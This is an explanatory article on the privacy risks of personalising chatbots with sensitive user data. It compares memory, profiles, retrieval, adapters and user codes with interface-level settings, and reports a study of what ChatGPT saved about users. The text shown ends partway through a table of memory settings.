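# Privacy risks of personalising language models with sensitive user data, and interface-level alternatives

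## What is a personalised chatbot, and which user data are sensitive?

A personalised chatbot is a conversational AI system that adapts its behaviour to the individual user. Two people can ask it the same question and get different answers because the system holds information about each of them, such as what they said in earlier chats, which answers they rated, or the software's guesses about their work, health or tastes. This information often makes the answers more useful, but it can also harm the person it describes if it reaches an employer or a thief, or appears in a conversation where it is inappropriate. Some adjustments need hardly any of it. A user who picks "short answers" from a menu tells the system how to respond while revealing very little about herself. Much of the argument over privacy concerns the open question of how much a chatbot needs to know about a person to serve them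 well.

### How a chatbot comes to answer two people differently

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

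p(w₁, …, wₜ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Each w is a word, and the upright bar means "given". A word's probability depends on the words before it, and the formula has no symbol for the person reading.

The model's input includes more than the user's question. The company that runs the chatbot normally adds a system prompt, which is instructions and background text placed before the user's message. The conversation follows, and all of this text has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once. If every user gets the same model and the same system prompt, the model can distinguish a nurse in Lagos from a student in Leeds only by what each of them types in that conversation. When they start a new chat, the model begins with the same input for both. Their answers may still differ because the software usually picks the next word partly at random, but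 that difference is unrelated to who they are.

Kirk and colleagues represent personalisation by adding the user, Uᵢ, as a further condition: p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ). The notation doesn't specify how to give the model information about the user. A developer can train the model further on one person's ratings. Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to have software paste text about the person into the context window, where the model processes it like any other text. Kirk and colleagues pointed out that context windows had grown long enough to hold an entire user profile, meaning a stored description of the user, whether stated by the user or inferred by the system.

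A chatbot's memory feature keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, by the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026), describes a chatbot with memory as a system that reads selected notes. OpenAI's product announcement *Dreaming* (June 2026) compares ChatGPT's answers with and without memory when a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends one particular trigger. OpenAI chose this example to sell the feature, so it shows how memory works but not how much it usually helps.

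Personalisation is easy to confuse with personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* (2025) uses "personality" only for human-like traits such as humour or scepticism. A company can give its chatbot a cheerful manner for all users without holding any information about them.

### From personal data to sensitive data

Personal data are any information about an identifiable person. Even a shoe size counts if a name is attached to it. Sensitive data are personal data whose exposure can seriously harm that person. They include the "special categories" of EU law, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but exposing someone's debts, which are not on that list, can do comparable damage. Profiling means using data about people to infer what they are like or what they will probably do, usually to decide how to treat them. For example, a shop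 profiles a customer when it sends her nappy coupons because her purchases resemble those of pregnant women.

She never told the shop that she was pregnant, so the pregnancy is inferred data, a fact (or a mistake) that a system deduces, as opposed to stated data, which the user supplies. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) heard of similar inferences when they interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about chatbots for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. One participant, who is blind and makes media about blindness, could not recall telling ChatGPT this and thought that it had "picked up on it" from the transcripts. Another, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had listed the clients' organisations as the participant's employers. A profile can do harm whether it is right or wrong, and users may have trouble correcting an entry they never wrote.

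People type sensitive things into chatbots during ordinary use. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in about 21% of them. This suggests that people routinely discuss health with chatbots, although the exact figure is unlikely to hold for other users because the donors came from a crowdwork site and a language model did the labelling.

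Whether a fact is sensitive depends a good deal on which other facts it can be combined with. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum illustrates this with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest reveals that the first person who confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Later, at a party, a guest mentions having been the first to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who has heard both can. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) compares this to a food chain, in which damaging facts higher up are derived from harmless ones lower down. She worries that the rules people accept for the harmless facts may be far too loose for the damaging ones.

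A chatbot profile can combine such facts from separate chats. Imagine a user who mentions in different conversations that she is 54, that she flies for a small regional airline, and that she has lately been losing words in mid-sentence. Her age and job together may be enough to narrow millions of people to a handful, and her employer would have a strong interest in the third remark. Zaman and Hoque built their risk scale with this in mind, giving age, gender and occupation their own category when a user mentions them to explain a medical question. They also found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record mentions of passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits.

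### Contextual integrity

A list of sensitive topics is not enough to tell when a use of information is wrong, because the same diagnosis belongs in a doctor's notes but not in a marketing database. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. This standard, which Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, does not require secrecy, so a patient can describe her symptoms to a doctor without giving up any privacy. Nissenbaum (2019) also rejects the idea that privacy consists in collecting as little information as possible.

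The theory describes each flow by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or for money. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has epilepsy and asks whether her medicine could be making her tired. A month later, with memory switched on, she asks the same chatbot to draft a job application, and the draft attributes a gap in her work history to her epilepsy treatment. The subject and the type of information are the same. But if she sends the application without noticing that line, a prospective employer receives the information, and Nissenbaum lists prospective employers among those from whom medical norms keep patient information. The transmission principle has also changed, because she shared her diagnosis to get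 advice about tiredness and the chatbot used it to write a job application.

Suppose she does spot the line and deletes it. The employer learns nothing and the chatbot company already had the diagnosis, but many people would still feel that something had gone wrong. Taheri and colleagues place the fault in the transmission principle, because memory makes a brief disclosure tied to one task persistent and available everywhere. Another answer is to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. The addition would help with a harder variant of the case, in which the letter never mentions epilepsy, so the user has no line to delete, but the chatbot suggests less demanding jobs with the diagnosis in its context window.

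Users often welcome the reuse of their information, and the theory allows for that. Seven of the 12 people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad when an assistant carried information about their disability or body forward, because they didn't have to explain it again. A wheelchair user liked getting accessible suggestions for outings. Another participant, who had deliberately kept a diet persona apart from other chats, asked where to have dinner with a friend and got a warning that the idea did not fit the diet. These users' reactions to the same feature depended mostly on whether the reused information was relevant.

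The theory is less helpful for identifying the norms. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. This works well in medicine, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Talking to a chatbot has no comparable tradition. Six of Taheri and colleagues' participants spoke more freely to a chatbot than to people, because they saw it as a helper that would not judge them. Three held back because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Twelve interviews cannot show how common each attitude is, but they cast doubt on any single norm a designer might appeal to.

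### The debate over personalised alignment

Researchers were discussing personalised chatbots before the large providers offered them. In *Personalisation within bounds* (March 2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues set out the benefits and risks of fitting language models to individuals. They began by criticising how developers do alignment, the training meant to make a model's behaviour match human preferences or values. Developers usually rely on ratings from paid workers, often fewer than a hundred. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data. On this view, the default model that everyone shares already reflects the preferences of a small group, and a model that adapts to each user would at least reflect those of the person using it.

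Their definition of personalisation covers values (the user's ideology or ethics), preferences (the length or formality of answers) and knowledge (retained information about the user). The privacy risks of these differ a good deal. A preference for short answers is of little value to an attacker, whereas retained knowledge can include anything the user has ever typed. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2024, sorts the effects as follows.

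| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the individual | Efficiency; usefulness; respect for values; user autonomy; empathy and companionship | Effort; dependency; bias reinforcement; essentialism and profiling; anthropomorphism; privacy |
| For society | Inclusion and accessibility; diversity and representation; democratisation and participation; labour productivity | Access disparities; polarisation; malicious use; labour displacement; environmental harms |

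"Essentialism" here means reducing a person to a few simple assumptions. The 2023 paper cites a system that scored speakers' values from single remarks, counting "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence. "Anthropomorphism" also matters for privacy, because people who treat a chatbot as a friend may tell it more.

Kirk and colleagues based the taxonomy on earlier lists of AI harms and on experience with social media and recommender systems. They called much of it informed speculation, and in the 2024 journal version they do not rank the risks by probability or severity. In the 2023 paper, they wrote that the privacy risk underpins all the other effects, since personalisation "is only possible by collecting user data", and that nobody yet knew what data, or how much, the task required. The 2024 version adds that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system learns traits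 implicitly, from cues in conversation, while explicit ratings take more effort from the user and do more to reinforce selection biases.

For limits, the 2023 paper proposed three tiers of rules:

- **Tier One** covers responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. The model's provider must block them for everyone.
- **Tier Two** covers what the provider, or a company building an application on the model, chooses to require or forbid. A firm might insist on several viewpoints whenever a user raises a contentious topic.
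- **Tier Three** belongs to the user, who can tailor whatever the other two leave open.

A lower tier can never override a higher one, so a user cannot personalise a chatbot to give bomb-making advice that its provider has prohibited. The journal version keeps this structure and describes it as legal bounds, then organisational bounds, with free personalisation inside both.

All of these tiers govern what the model may produce, but they don't limit what a company may collect to produce it. Kirk and colleagues leave that largely to existing data-protection law. The journal version even lists "memory retainers", along with reading level and style, as things that users might control with complete freedom, on the grounds that they create few risks to others. Even if that is true, the person the memory describes is the most exposed, and the framework offers her little beyond the freedom to choose.

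In 2023 this gap was mostly theoretical, because personalised models had yet to reach public products like ChatGPT. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024 and has since added a background process that draws on past chats without the user asking it to remember anything. By September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity all had a memory feature, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026). Users can also move their profiles between assistants. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026, with which a user copies a prompt into a rival assistant, pastes the resulting summary of herself into Gemini, and presses "Add memory".

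## How does personalising the model differ from personalising the interface?

In model-level personalisation, the model receives or has learned information about the user as a person. This information may be stored in the model's weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model writes), in a learned code that represents the user, or in a profile or memory that software adds to the model's input. Interface-level personalisation works through controls or presentation, and the system receives a chosen setting instead of a description of the person.

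These are working definitions, because researchers use the words in different ways. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, use "model level" only for methods that train extra weights and classify profile text as "input level". Another survey, *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), defines levels by how many people share an adaptation: one user, a group with similar traits, or the general public. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, also count a changed interface as personalisation if the change is based on information about the user. None of these schemes classifies methods by what the system has to know about someone, which matters most for privacy.

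In symbols, let x be the user's message and M the model, so that M(x) is the answer anybody would get.

- **Model-level:** M(x, p), where p describes the person.
- **Interface-level:** M(x, c) or R(M(x), c), where c is a setting that the user has chosen and R changes only the presentation.

If c is "short sentences", the software can add that instruction to the prompt, which gives M(x, c). If c is "large type", the model writes its usual answer and the screen shows it in larger letters, which gives R(M(x), c). The description p can contain much more detail. Liu and colleagues list names, occupations, past dialogues, reviews and ratings among the data that personalised models use, as well as information about friends and family members, who may never have used the chatbot.

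M(x, p) also covers methods that alter the model itself. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) represents a personalised model as Mᵢ = personalize(M, Pᵢ), where Pᵢ is the profile of user i and "personalize" may change either the model's weights or its input.

Two users can test the difference by typing the same question and choosing the same setting. Under M(x, c), they get the same answer, apart from random variation in wording, because nothing else about them enters the calculation. Under M(x, p), they usually get different answers. Neither formula protects what people type in x, so a user who writes "I have epilepsy" discloses it to the system whatever her settings.

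### How information about a user reaches the model

**Profile text.** The most common method is to put a written description of the user in the system prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two versions of this for *PRISM-X*, an experiment that compared several ways of personalising a model. The first turned facts such as age, gender and employment status into a short description, averaging 175 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For the second, another language model condensed those facts, the user's own account of how AI should behave, and their past conversations and ratings into a brief profile. The software then added the raw facts and the profile to the prompt, together averaging 581 tokens. The model's weights don't change. The software stores the profile in a database between chats and copies it into the prompt when the user returns.

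Because the profile is in ordinary language, a user could read all of it if the company let her, but ChatGPT's memory summary shows only some of it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and the list of sources that can appear below an answer may not show every factor that shaped the answer. So a user who finds nothing about her health in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT won't use information about her health.

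Deleting a line from a profile is easy, but the information usually remains in the source it came from. To remove something from ChatGPT's saved memories, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check their files, connected apps and other chats for copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but does not delete the information from its source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

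**Retrieval.** A person's emails or chat history may be far too long to paste into every prompt. Retrieval deals with this by searching the user's records for the few that seem relevant to the current request. In a simplified version of Salemi and Zamani's formula:

answer = M(x + the k records in P that best match x)

One task in these experiments was to write a subject line for an email. The software searches the user's old emails for those most similar to the new one. Some search methods count shared words, while others convert each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software places the best matches (four in these experiments), each with its subject line, before the request, and the model continues the pattern.

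Although only four records enter the prompt, the system has to store every record, because nobody knows which four a future question will call for. Retrieval therefore tends to keep more raw material than a short profile does. The user can read the records, which are often her own writing, but she may not know which ones shaped a given answer. To delete a record properly, the company also has to remove its embedding and any summary made from it. It doesn't have to retrain the model, because the information never entered the weights.

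**Adapters.** A company could instead train the model on one person's writing. Keeping a full copy of the model for each user would be very expensive: Salemi and Zamani put the model they used at 45 gigabytes, or 45,000 terabytes for a million users. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software loads on top of a shared model. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works as follows:

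W = W₀ + AB

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, and training does not change it. Training changes only A and B, two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. With a "rank" of 64, meaning that A has 64 columns and B has 64 rows, the adapter needs 524,288 numbers for that table. A lower rank makes the adapter smaller, and Salemi and Zamani's smallest adapters took 55 megabytes per user.

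To train an adapter, the software turns the user's documents into examples. For each old email, the model learns to produce the subject line from the text. Tweets have no subject line, so the model learns to complete a tweet from its beginning. After enough training, the adapter shifts the model's output towards what the user would write.

Adapters can need a lot of data from each user. Across seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.92%, while adapters improved on it by only 1.07%. Adapters tended to help more when the user had more documents, and Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' weak result to the shortage of data per person. So a company that relies on adapters has a reason to collect more data from each user.

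An adapter may expose private data even though it is a file of unlabelled numbers that nobody can usefully read. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* tested methods of this kind with an attack that extracts training data. The methods carried lower privacy risks than ordinary fine-tuning (further training of the model's own weights), although some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation.

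Deletion depends on whether users share any weights. If an adapter has learned from one person alone, the company can delete the file along with the documents behind it, and nobody else's model changes. Many designs save space by sharing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, a system for predicting how individuals will answer survey questions, first train a common adapter on everyone's responses and split it into three parts, U, Σ and V. They then give each user u a small correction, Cᵤ:

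Wᵤ = W₀ + s·U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ + αᵤβᵤᵀ

Here s sets the strength of the adapter, and the raised T means that a table or list has its rows and columns swapped. αᵤ and βᵤ are two more lists of numbers for that user, which capture quirks that the shared parts miss. At rank 64, Cᵤ has 4,096 numbers per table of weights. The company can erase these personal parts quickly, but the user's answers also helped to set U, Σ and V. To remove their influence there, it would have to retrain the shared adapter without her answers and then redo every other user's correction, since each one was fitted to the old version.

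Salemi and Zamani object to shared adapters because one user's information might influence what another user sees. They describe their own approach, which gives each user a separate adapter, as privacy-preserving, and they define a privacy violation as the model revealing one user's confidential information to another. This definition is too narrow for users who worry about the company itself, which could keep everyone's personal adapters on its own servers without violating anyone's privacy in this sense.

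**Learned user codes.** A language model converts every token into an embedding before it does anything else. A user code is a short series of embeddings that corresponds to no actual words. The software places it in front of the user's message, and it pushes the answer towards what that user tends to like. Kirk and colleagues gave each person a code ten tokens long, calculated as:

eᵢ = V·wᵢ

- **eᵢ** is the code for user i.
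- **V** is a bank of K components that all users share, each with the same shape as a finished code. (It is unrelated to the V in *Aplaud*.)
- **wᵢ** is a list of K numbers that belongs to user i and fixes how much of each component goes into her code.

If K were 3 and a user's numbers were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, her code would be mostly the first component, with a little of the other two. Another user would get a different blend of the same three.

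Training sets these numbers using users' choices between pairs of answers. Each training example contains a message, two answers, the user's ID and which answer the user preferred. Training adjusts V, every user's wᵢ and the model's own weights together to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Part of the training uses a generic code, e₀, so that the model also works for people it has no data on. The method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which aimed to infer preferences that users reveal in their feedback without stating them.

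Codes of this sort may need little data per person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also represents a user as a weighted mix of shared components, in this case functions that score answers, and estimates the weights from ten responses. But even a few choices can be revealing. The ratings behind the PRISM-X codes came partly from conversations in which researchers had asked people to discuss their values or something controversial.

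A user who asked to see her code would get a list of unlabelled numbers. Sampson and Bogen write that in user modelling generally, it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a representation has captured, let alone to let users see or control them. If the company deletes wᵢ, the user goes back to the generic code, but her choices have still shaped V and the model's weights, and removing that influence would again mean retraining.

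The same is true of a model trained on everyone's ratings without user codes. Kirk and colleagues tested one, and participants liked it almost as much as the version with codes. This kind of model has learned from personal data but isn't personalised, because everyone gets the same M(x).

| Method | What the company collects | Where it sits | Can the user read it? | What deletion takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
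| Profile text | Stated and inferred facts | Database, then each prompt | Yes, if the company shows all of it | Removing the entry and its sources |
| Retrieval | Whole records, such as emails or chats | Searchable store | Yes, but perhaps not which ones shaped an answer | Removing the record, its embedding and any summary |
| Adapter | Enough writing or choices to train on | Weight file, sometimes with a shared part | No | Deleting the file and retraining any shared part |
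| User code | Choices between answers, with a user ID | Short list of numbers, plus the shared model | No | Deleting the list and retraining the shared model |
| Interface control | The chosen setting | Account or device | Yes | Resetting the control |

### Personalisation and customisation

In 2010, S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe of Pennsylvania State University drew a related distinction in their research on websites. They published two experiments that separated personalisation, in which the system tailors content without active input from the user, from customisation, in which the user does the tailoring. According to the university's news release, *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010), "power users", who were comfortable with technology, enjoyed a news site more when they could adjust it themselves. Other people preferred a site that adjusted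 itself to their browsing in one earlier session.

In the second experiment, a notice told people that the site either "may use" or "will not use" their browsing information. This partly reversed the preferences. When promised privacy, power users became more willing to let the site tailor content for them, while the others now preferred content they had customised themselves. So a preference for control seems to depend a good deal on what people believe will happen to their data, rather than being a fixed trait of experts.

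Customisation traditionally meant modest changes, such as the fonts, colours, speed-dial numbers and command menus mentioned in Marathe and Sundar's *What drives customization?* (2011). *Examining the mechanisms underlying the persuasive effects*, on tailored webpages, extends the idea to radio buttons and checkboxes that let readers fit content to their interests and learning styles. Customisation requires effort from users, and *Proactive vs. reactive personalization* warns that constant requests for user action can spoil the experience.

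Customisation often coincides with interface-level personalisation, but the two are different. Sundar and Marathe were concerned with who does the tailoring, whereas the model-level and interface-level definitions concern what the system knows. A user who types her medical history into a settings page is customising the chatbot, but she is also creating a profile of herself. User codes can likewise be learned from users' ratings, which makes them a form of active personalisation (adaptation to preferences the user deliberately gives), but they are still stored representations of the person.

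### Dyslexia and a peanut allergy

A user with dyslexia may find ChatGPT's long paragraphs hard to read. The system could store "user has dyslexia" and include it in later prompts, but the model would then have to guess how the diagnosis should change its answers. It might shorten its sentences, which she would like, or simplify the ideas, which she never asked for. The entry would also be available to the model when she wants help with a job application, where it may be as unwelcome as the epilepsy diagnosis in the earlier example.

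Her other option is to set "short sentences, plain words", which describes the answer she wants without giving the reason. People reading in a second language or on a phone might choose it too, so the setting is only weak evidence of dyslexia. It may also serve her better than disclosing the diagnosis, because people with dyslexia don't all want the same changes. R can widen the line spacing or read the text aloud without sending the model anything.

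The style setting helps her less when the diagnosis affects what an answer should say. If she asks how to prepare for a law exam, a model that has the diagnosis can suggest applying for extra time, but a model with only the style setting has no basis for doing so. She could mention her dyslexia in that conversation, which would make it part of x. If no memory feature saves it, the model won't have it in her next chat. Sampson and Bogen caution that the company may still keep a log of the conversation.

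A peanut allergy leaves much less room for this kind of substitution. If a user asks for a noodle recipe, an answer can be "concise", "friendly" and in "plain words" and still include a peanut butter sauce. Changing the typeface would not make that recipe safe. The allergy has to affect the content of the answer, so the model has to receive that information.

A checkbox marked "no peanuts" works as an interface control for someone who merely dislikes the taste. It is not enough for a user with an allergy, who may be unable to eat a biscuit from a factory that also handles peanuts. If the designer relabels the box "peanut allergy", the answers can take account of traces, but the system then holds a medical fact about the user, just as it would if she had described her allergy in a paragraph.

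The model needs the fact, but that doesn't settle who should store it or for how long. She could keep it out of her profile by typing it each time she asks about food, but forgetting once could put her in hospital. Automatic memory could miss it too, since ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail from past chats, and OpenAI tells users to put anything it should always remember into saved memories. Retrieval can also miss the relevant record, and Salemi and Zamani found that it tended to help less as profiles grew. For a fact like this, a short entry that the user writes and can check is probably safer than a large profile that the system infers, and it reveals less.

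### Cases near the boundary

Custom instructions are free text that a user writes once and ChatGPT applies to all her chats. Boston College's guide, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, describes an earlier version with two boxes, one for what ChatGPT should know about the user and one for how it should respond. These two boxes match p and c almost exactly. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) still describes custom instructions as covering both purposes.

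The feature as a whole therefore belongs to neither level, and it makes more sense to classify what people write in it. "Use bullet points" is a setting, while "I am a nurse with two children and type 1 diabetes" is a profile, even though the user wrote it. An instruction such as "write as you would for someone with dyslexia" is both, because it reveals nearly as much as stating the diagnosis.

Changing or deleting custom instructions does not necessarily remove every copy of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that users can edit or delete them at any time, but earlier versions remain in the chat history until the user clears those conversations. OpenAI also uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless the user opts out, and plug-ins made by other companies may receive relevant parts. These practices pose little risk to a user whose instructions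 contain only formatting preferences, such as "use bullet points".

Saved slider positions are easier to classify: they count as interface-level as long as the model gets only the current positions. Suppose a chatbot has three sliders, for length, formality and reading level, with five positions each, and stores the positions in the user's account. They are personal data, but they reveal very little about the user. There are only 125 combinations, so among a million users, an average of 8,000 would share each combination. Custom instructions, by contrast, allow 1,500 characters on a free account, which is enough to identify someone.

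The privacy of a simple control, such as a reading-level setting, depends partly on whether the company stores only the latest value. If it logs every adjustment with a date, and an elderly user's reading level drops a notch every few months, the company may be able to infer something about her health that it couldn't from any single setting.

A slider can still be an interface-level control when it changes the model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe systems that train several versions of a model, each for a different preference, and then merge the weights in proportions that suit the user. If she sets the proportions herself, say 60% brevity and 40% friendliness, the model changes, but the only information the system gains about her is the two numbers she chose. These numbers are mathematically close to a user code, which is also a list of proportions. The important differences are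 that her numbers have names and that she picked them. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups "steerable" models that respond to stated preferences with models that respond to a description of the user, so the same technology can serve either approach.

The hardest case is a control that silently learns from behaviour. Suppose a user sets a slider for detail to the middle. Over the following weeks, the software records how far she scrolls and how often she interrupts an answer, and it moves the slider for her. The model still receives only the slider's position, so the formula is still M(x, c). But c is now calculated as c = g(h), where h is the record of her behaviour, and the system has to keep h or a summary of it. The stranger who once picked the same position will soon get different answers, because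 he scrolls differently.

Under the working definitions, this slider belongs with model-level personalisation because its position is now inferred data about the user, and so a very small profile, rather than a setting she chose. Showing her the slider as it moves would help, because she could at least see and correct the inference. The software could also ask before each change ("You often stop long answers. Make them shorter?"), so that she chooses the setting again, but it would still have to monitor her reading to know when to ask.

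## What do chatbot providers store about users, and what else do they use it for?

A chatbot with automatic memory keeps information that the user never asked it to keep. Usually only the user and the company can see this information, but researchers were able to examine it directly when ChatGPT users requested copies of their own data and shared them.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

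Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Each used the right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to request their data from OpenAI, then uploaded the files to the researchers' website. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations and smaller sums for other files. They gathered the data between July 2025 and January 2026 and left out the file containing each person's name, phone number and email address.

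*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about 80 of these people. ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", and each use left a line in the exported files. The researchers searched for these lines to recover the text of each memory and the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories for 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it saved a memory for roughly one in eleven user messages.

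To check whether users had asked for each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, so they concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without being asked. A keyword search misses requests that people phrase differently, and the phrases listed in the paper are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The real share of requests may therefore be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the entries. Such a large share of unrequested entries is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description from June 2026, which said that saved memories had "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore.

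The researchers next gave the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label the entries. It found personal data in 28% of them and special-category data in 7%, or roughly 140 entries. Health appeared in 61% of the special-category entries. These entries were spread across many people:

| | Share of the 2,050 entries | Share of the 65 people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
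| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | about 4% | 35% |

These percentages are approximate. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. The 28% also probably understates the share of entries that are legally personal data, because GPT-4o judged only their text. An entry like "User likes Nirvana" identifies nobody by itself, but OpenAI stores it in an account that usually has a name and an email address attached, which makes it personal data.

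Legal categories miss some of the most revealing entries, such as one recording a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Dash and colleagues so also labelled entries that described a person's mental state, using seven categories from developmental psychology. At least one category applied to 52% of entries, and 97% of the people with memories had at least one such entry. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, far more often than it did for the legal categories.

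The paper's category of "psychological insights" is broad. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, made up 73% of these entries, intentions 16%, emotions 14% and beliefs 11%, with some entries falling under more than one type. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors and were short of money. The category also included an entry about a user comparing their hair to a basket of bananas, so the 52% figure shouldn't be read as the share of entries that were intimate. ChatGPT recorded what people wanted much more often than passing moods. Goals and wishes tend to stay true for longer, which makes them more useful for personalisation and for anyone trying to influence the person.

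Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. The figure comes from a count of matching words:

overlap = words in the memory that also appear in the user's history ÷ all words in the memory

The average word overlap was 84% when the researchers compared each memory with the user's full history, but only 47% when they compared it with the message that had triggered it. A long history contains most common words anyway, and the researchers included ChatGPT's earlier memories in it, so a new memory could match one that ChatGPT had already written. Word overlap is also a poor test of truth. "User hates Nirvana" would score almost as well as "User likes Nirvana" for a fan of the band.

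In a second test, which gives a better idea of accuracy, GPT-4o rated how well each user's history supported each memory. It judged that 77% of the memories directly repeated, paraphrased or summarised what users had said. A further 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support, and 4% had no support or contradicted the user. People who checked 50 of the memories agreed with these ratings about 94% of the time. Some memories scored low only because the information had come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. Others were guesses by ChatGPT. For example, when one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, although the request could have been for a friend's party.

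On this evidence, saved memories were mostly accurate, so the main concern is how much true information ChatGPT saved without being asked. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. Dash and colleagues checked that statement on January 23, 2026, and contrasted it with the special-category entries they had found. Users may have explicitly requested some of those entries, which OpenAI's rule allowed, but they requested so few entries overall that requests probably don't explain most of them.

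The sample can't show how common any of this is among all ChatGPT users. Of the 80 people, 58 were men, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and all used ChatGPT heavily. They had also agreed to share their chat histories with strangers, which people with very sensitive conversations may have been less willing to do. Most of the percentages are of entries rather than people, so a few people with long lists could have strongly affected them.

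### The system has changed since

All 2,050 entries came from the list of saved memories. The study did not measure what ChatGPT had learned from past chats through "dreaming", a background process that OpenAI introduced in April 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list with a broader summary that a new version of dreaming keeps up to date. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) reports that the launch began on June 4 with paying users in the United States.

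The share of entries that users initiate is harder to define under this system, because Dreaming combines material from many conversations and there may be no single message that triggered an entry. Dreaming also removes some of the errors in the old list. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This is convenient for the user, but it turns a note that would have gone out of date into a lasting record of where she has been.

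Part of the study gives a rough idea of what a more thorough memory might contain. While developing Attribution Shield, a tool that helps users reword sensitive questions, Dash and colleagues set up smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing and had them write a memory for every user message in a test set, including the many that ChatGPT had skipped. The share of entries with sensitive information rose modestly, from 28% to between 32% and 35% depending on the method, but the models also wrote several times as many entries. Because the models only imitated the old system, these results don't show what dreaming actually stores.

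### Memory settings in late 2026

ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now have fairly similar memory features, but their settings differ in some important ways. The table is based on OpenAI's help page as of October 2026 and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* as of November 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | Not stated on the help page | On |
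| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Chats, plus tasks the user delegates to Claude in the cloud |
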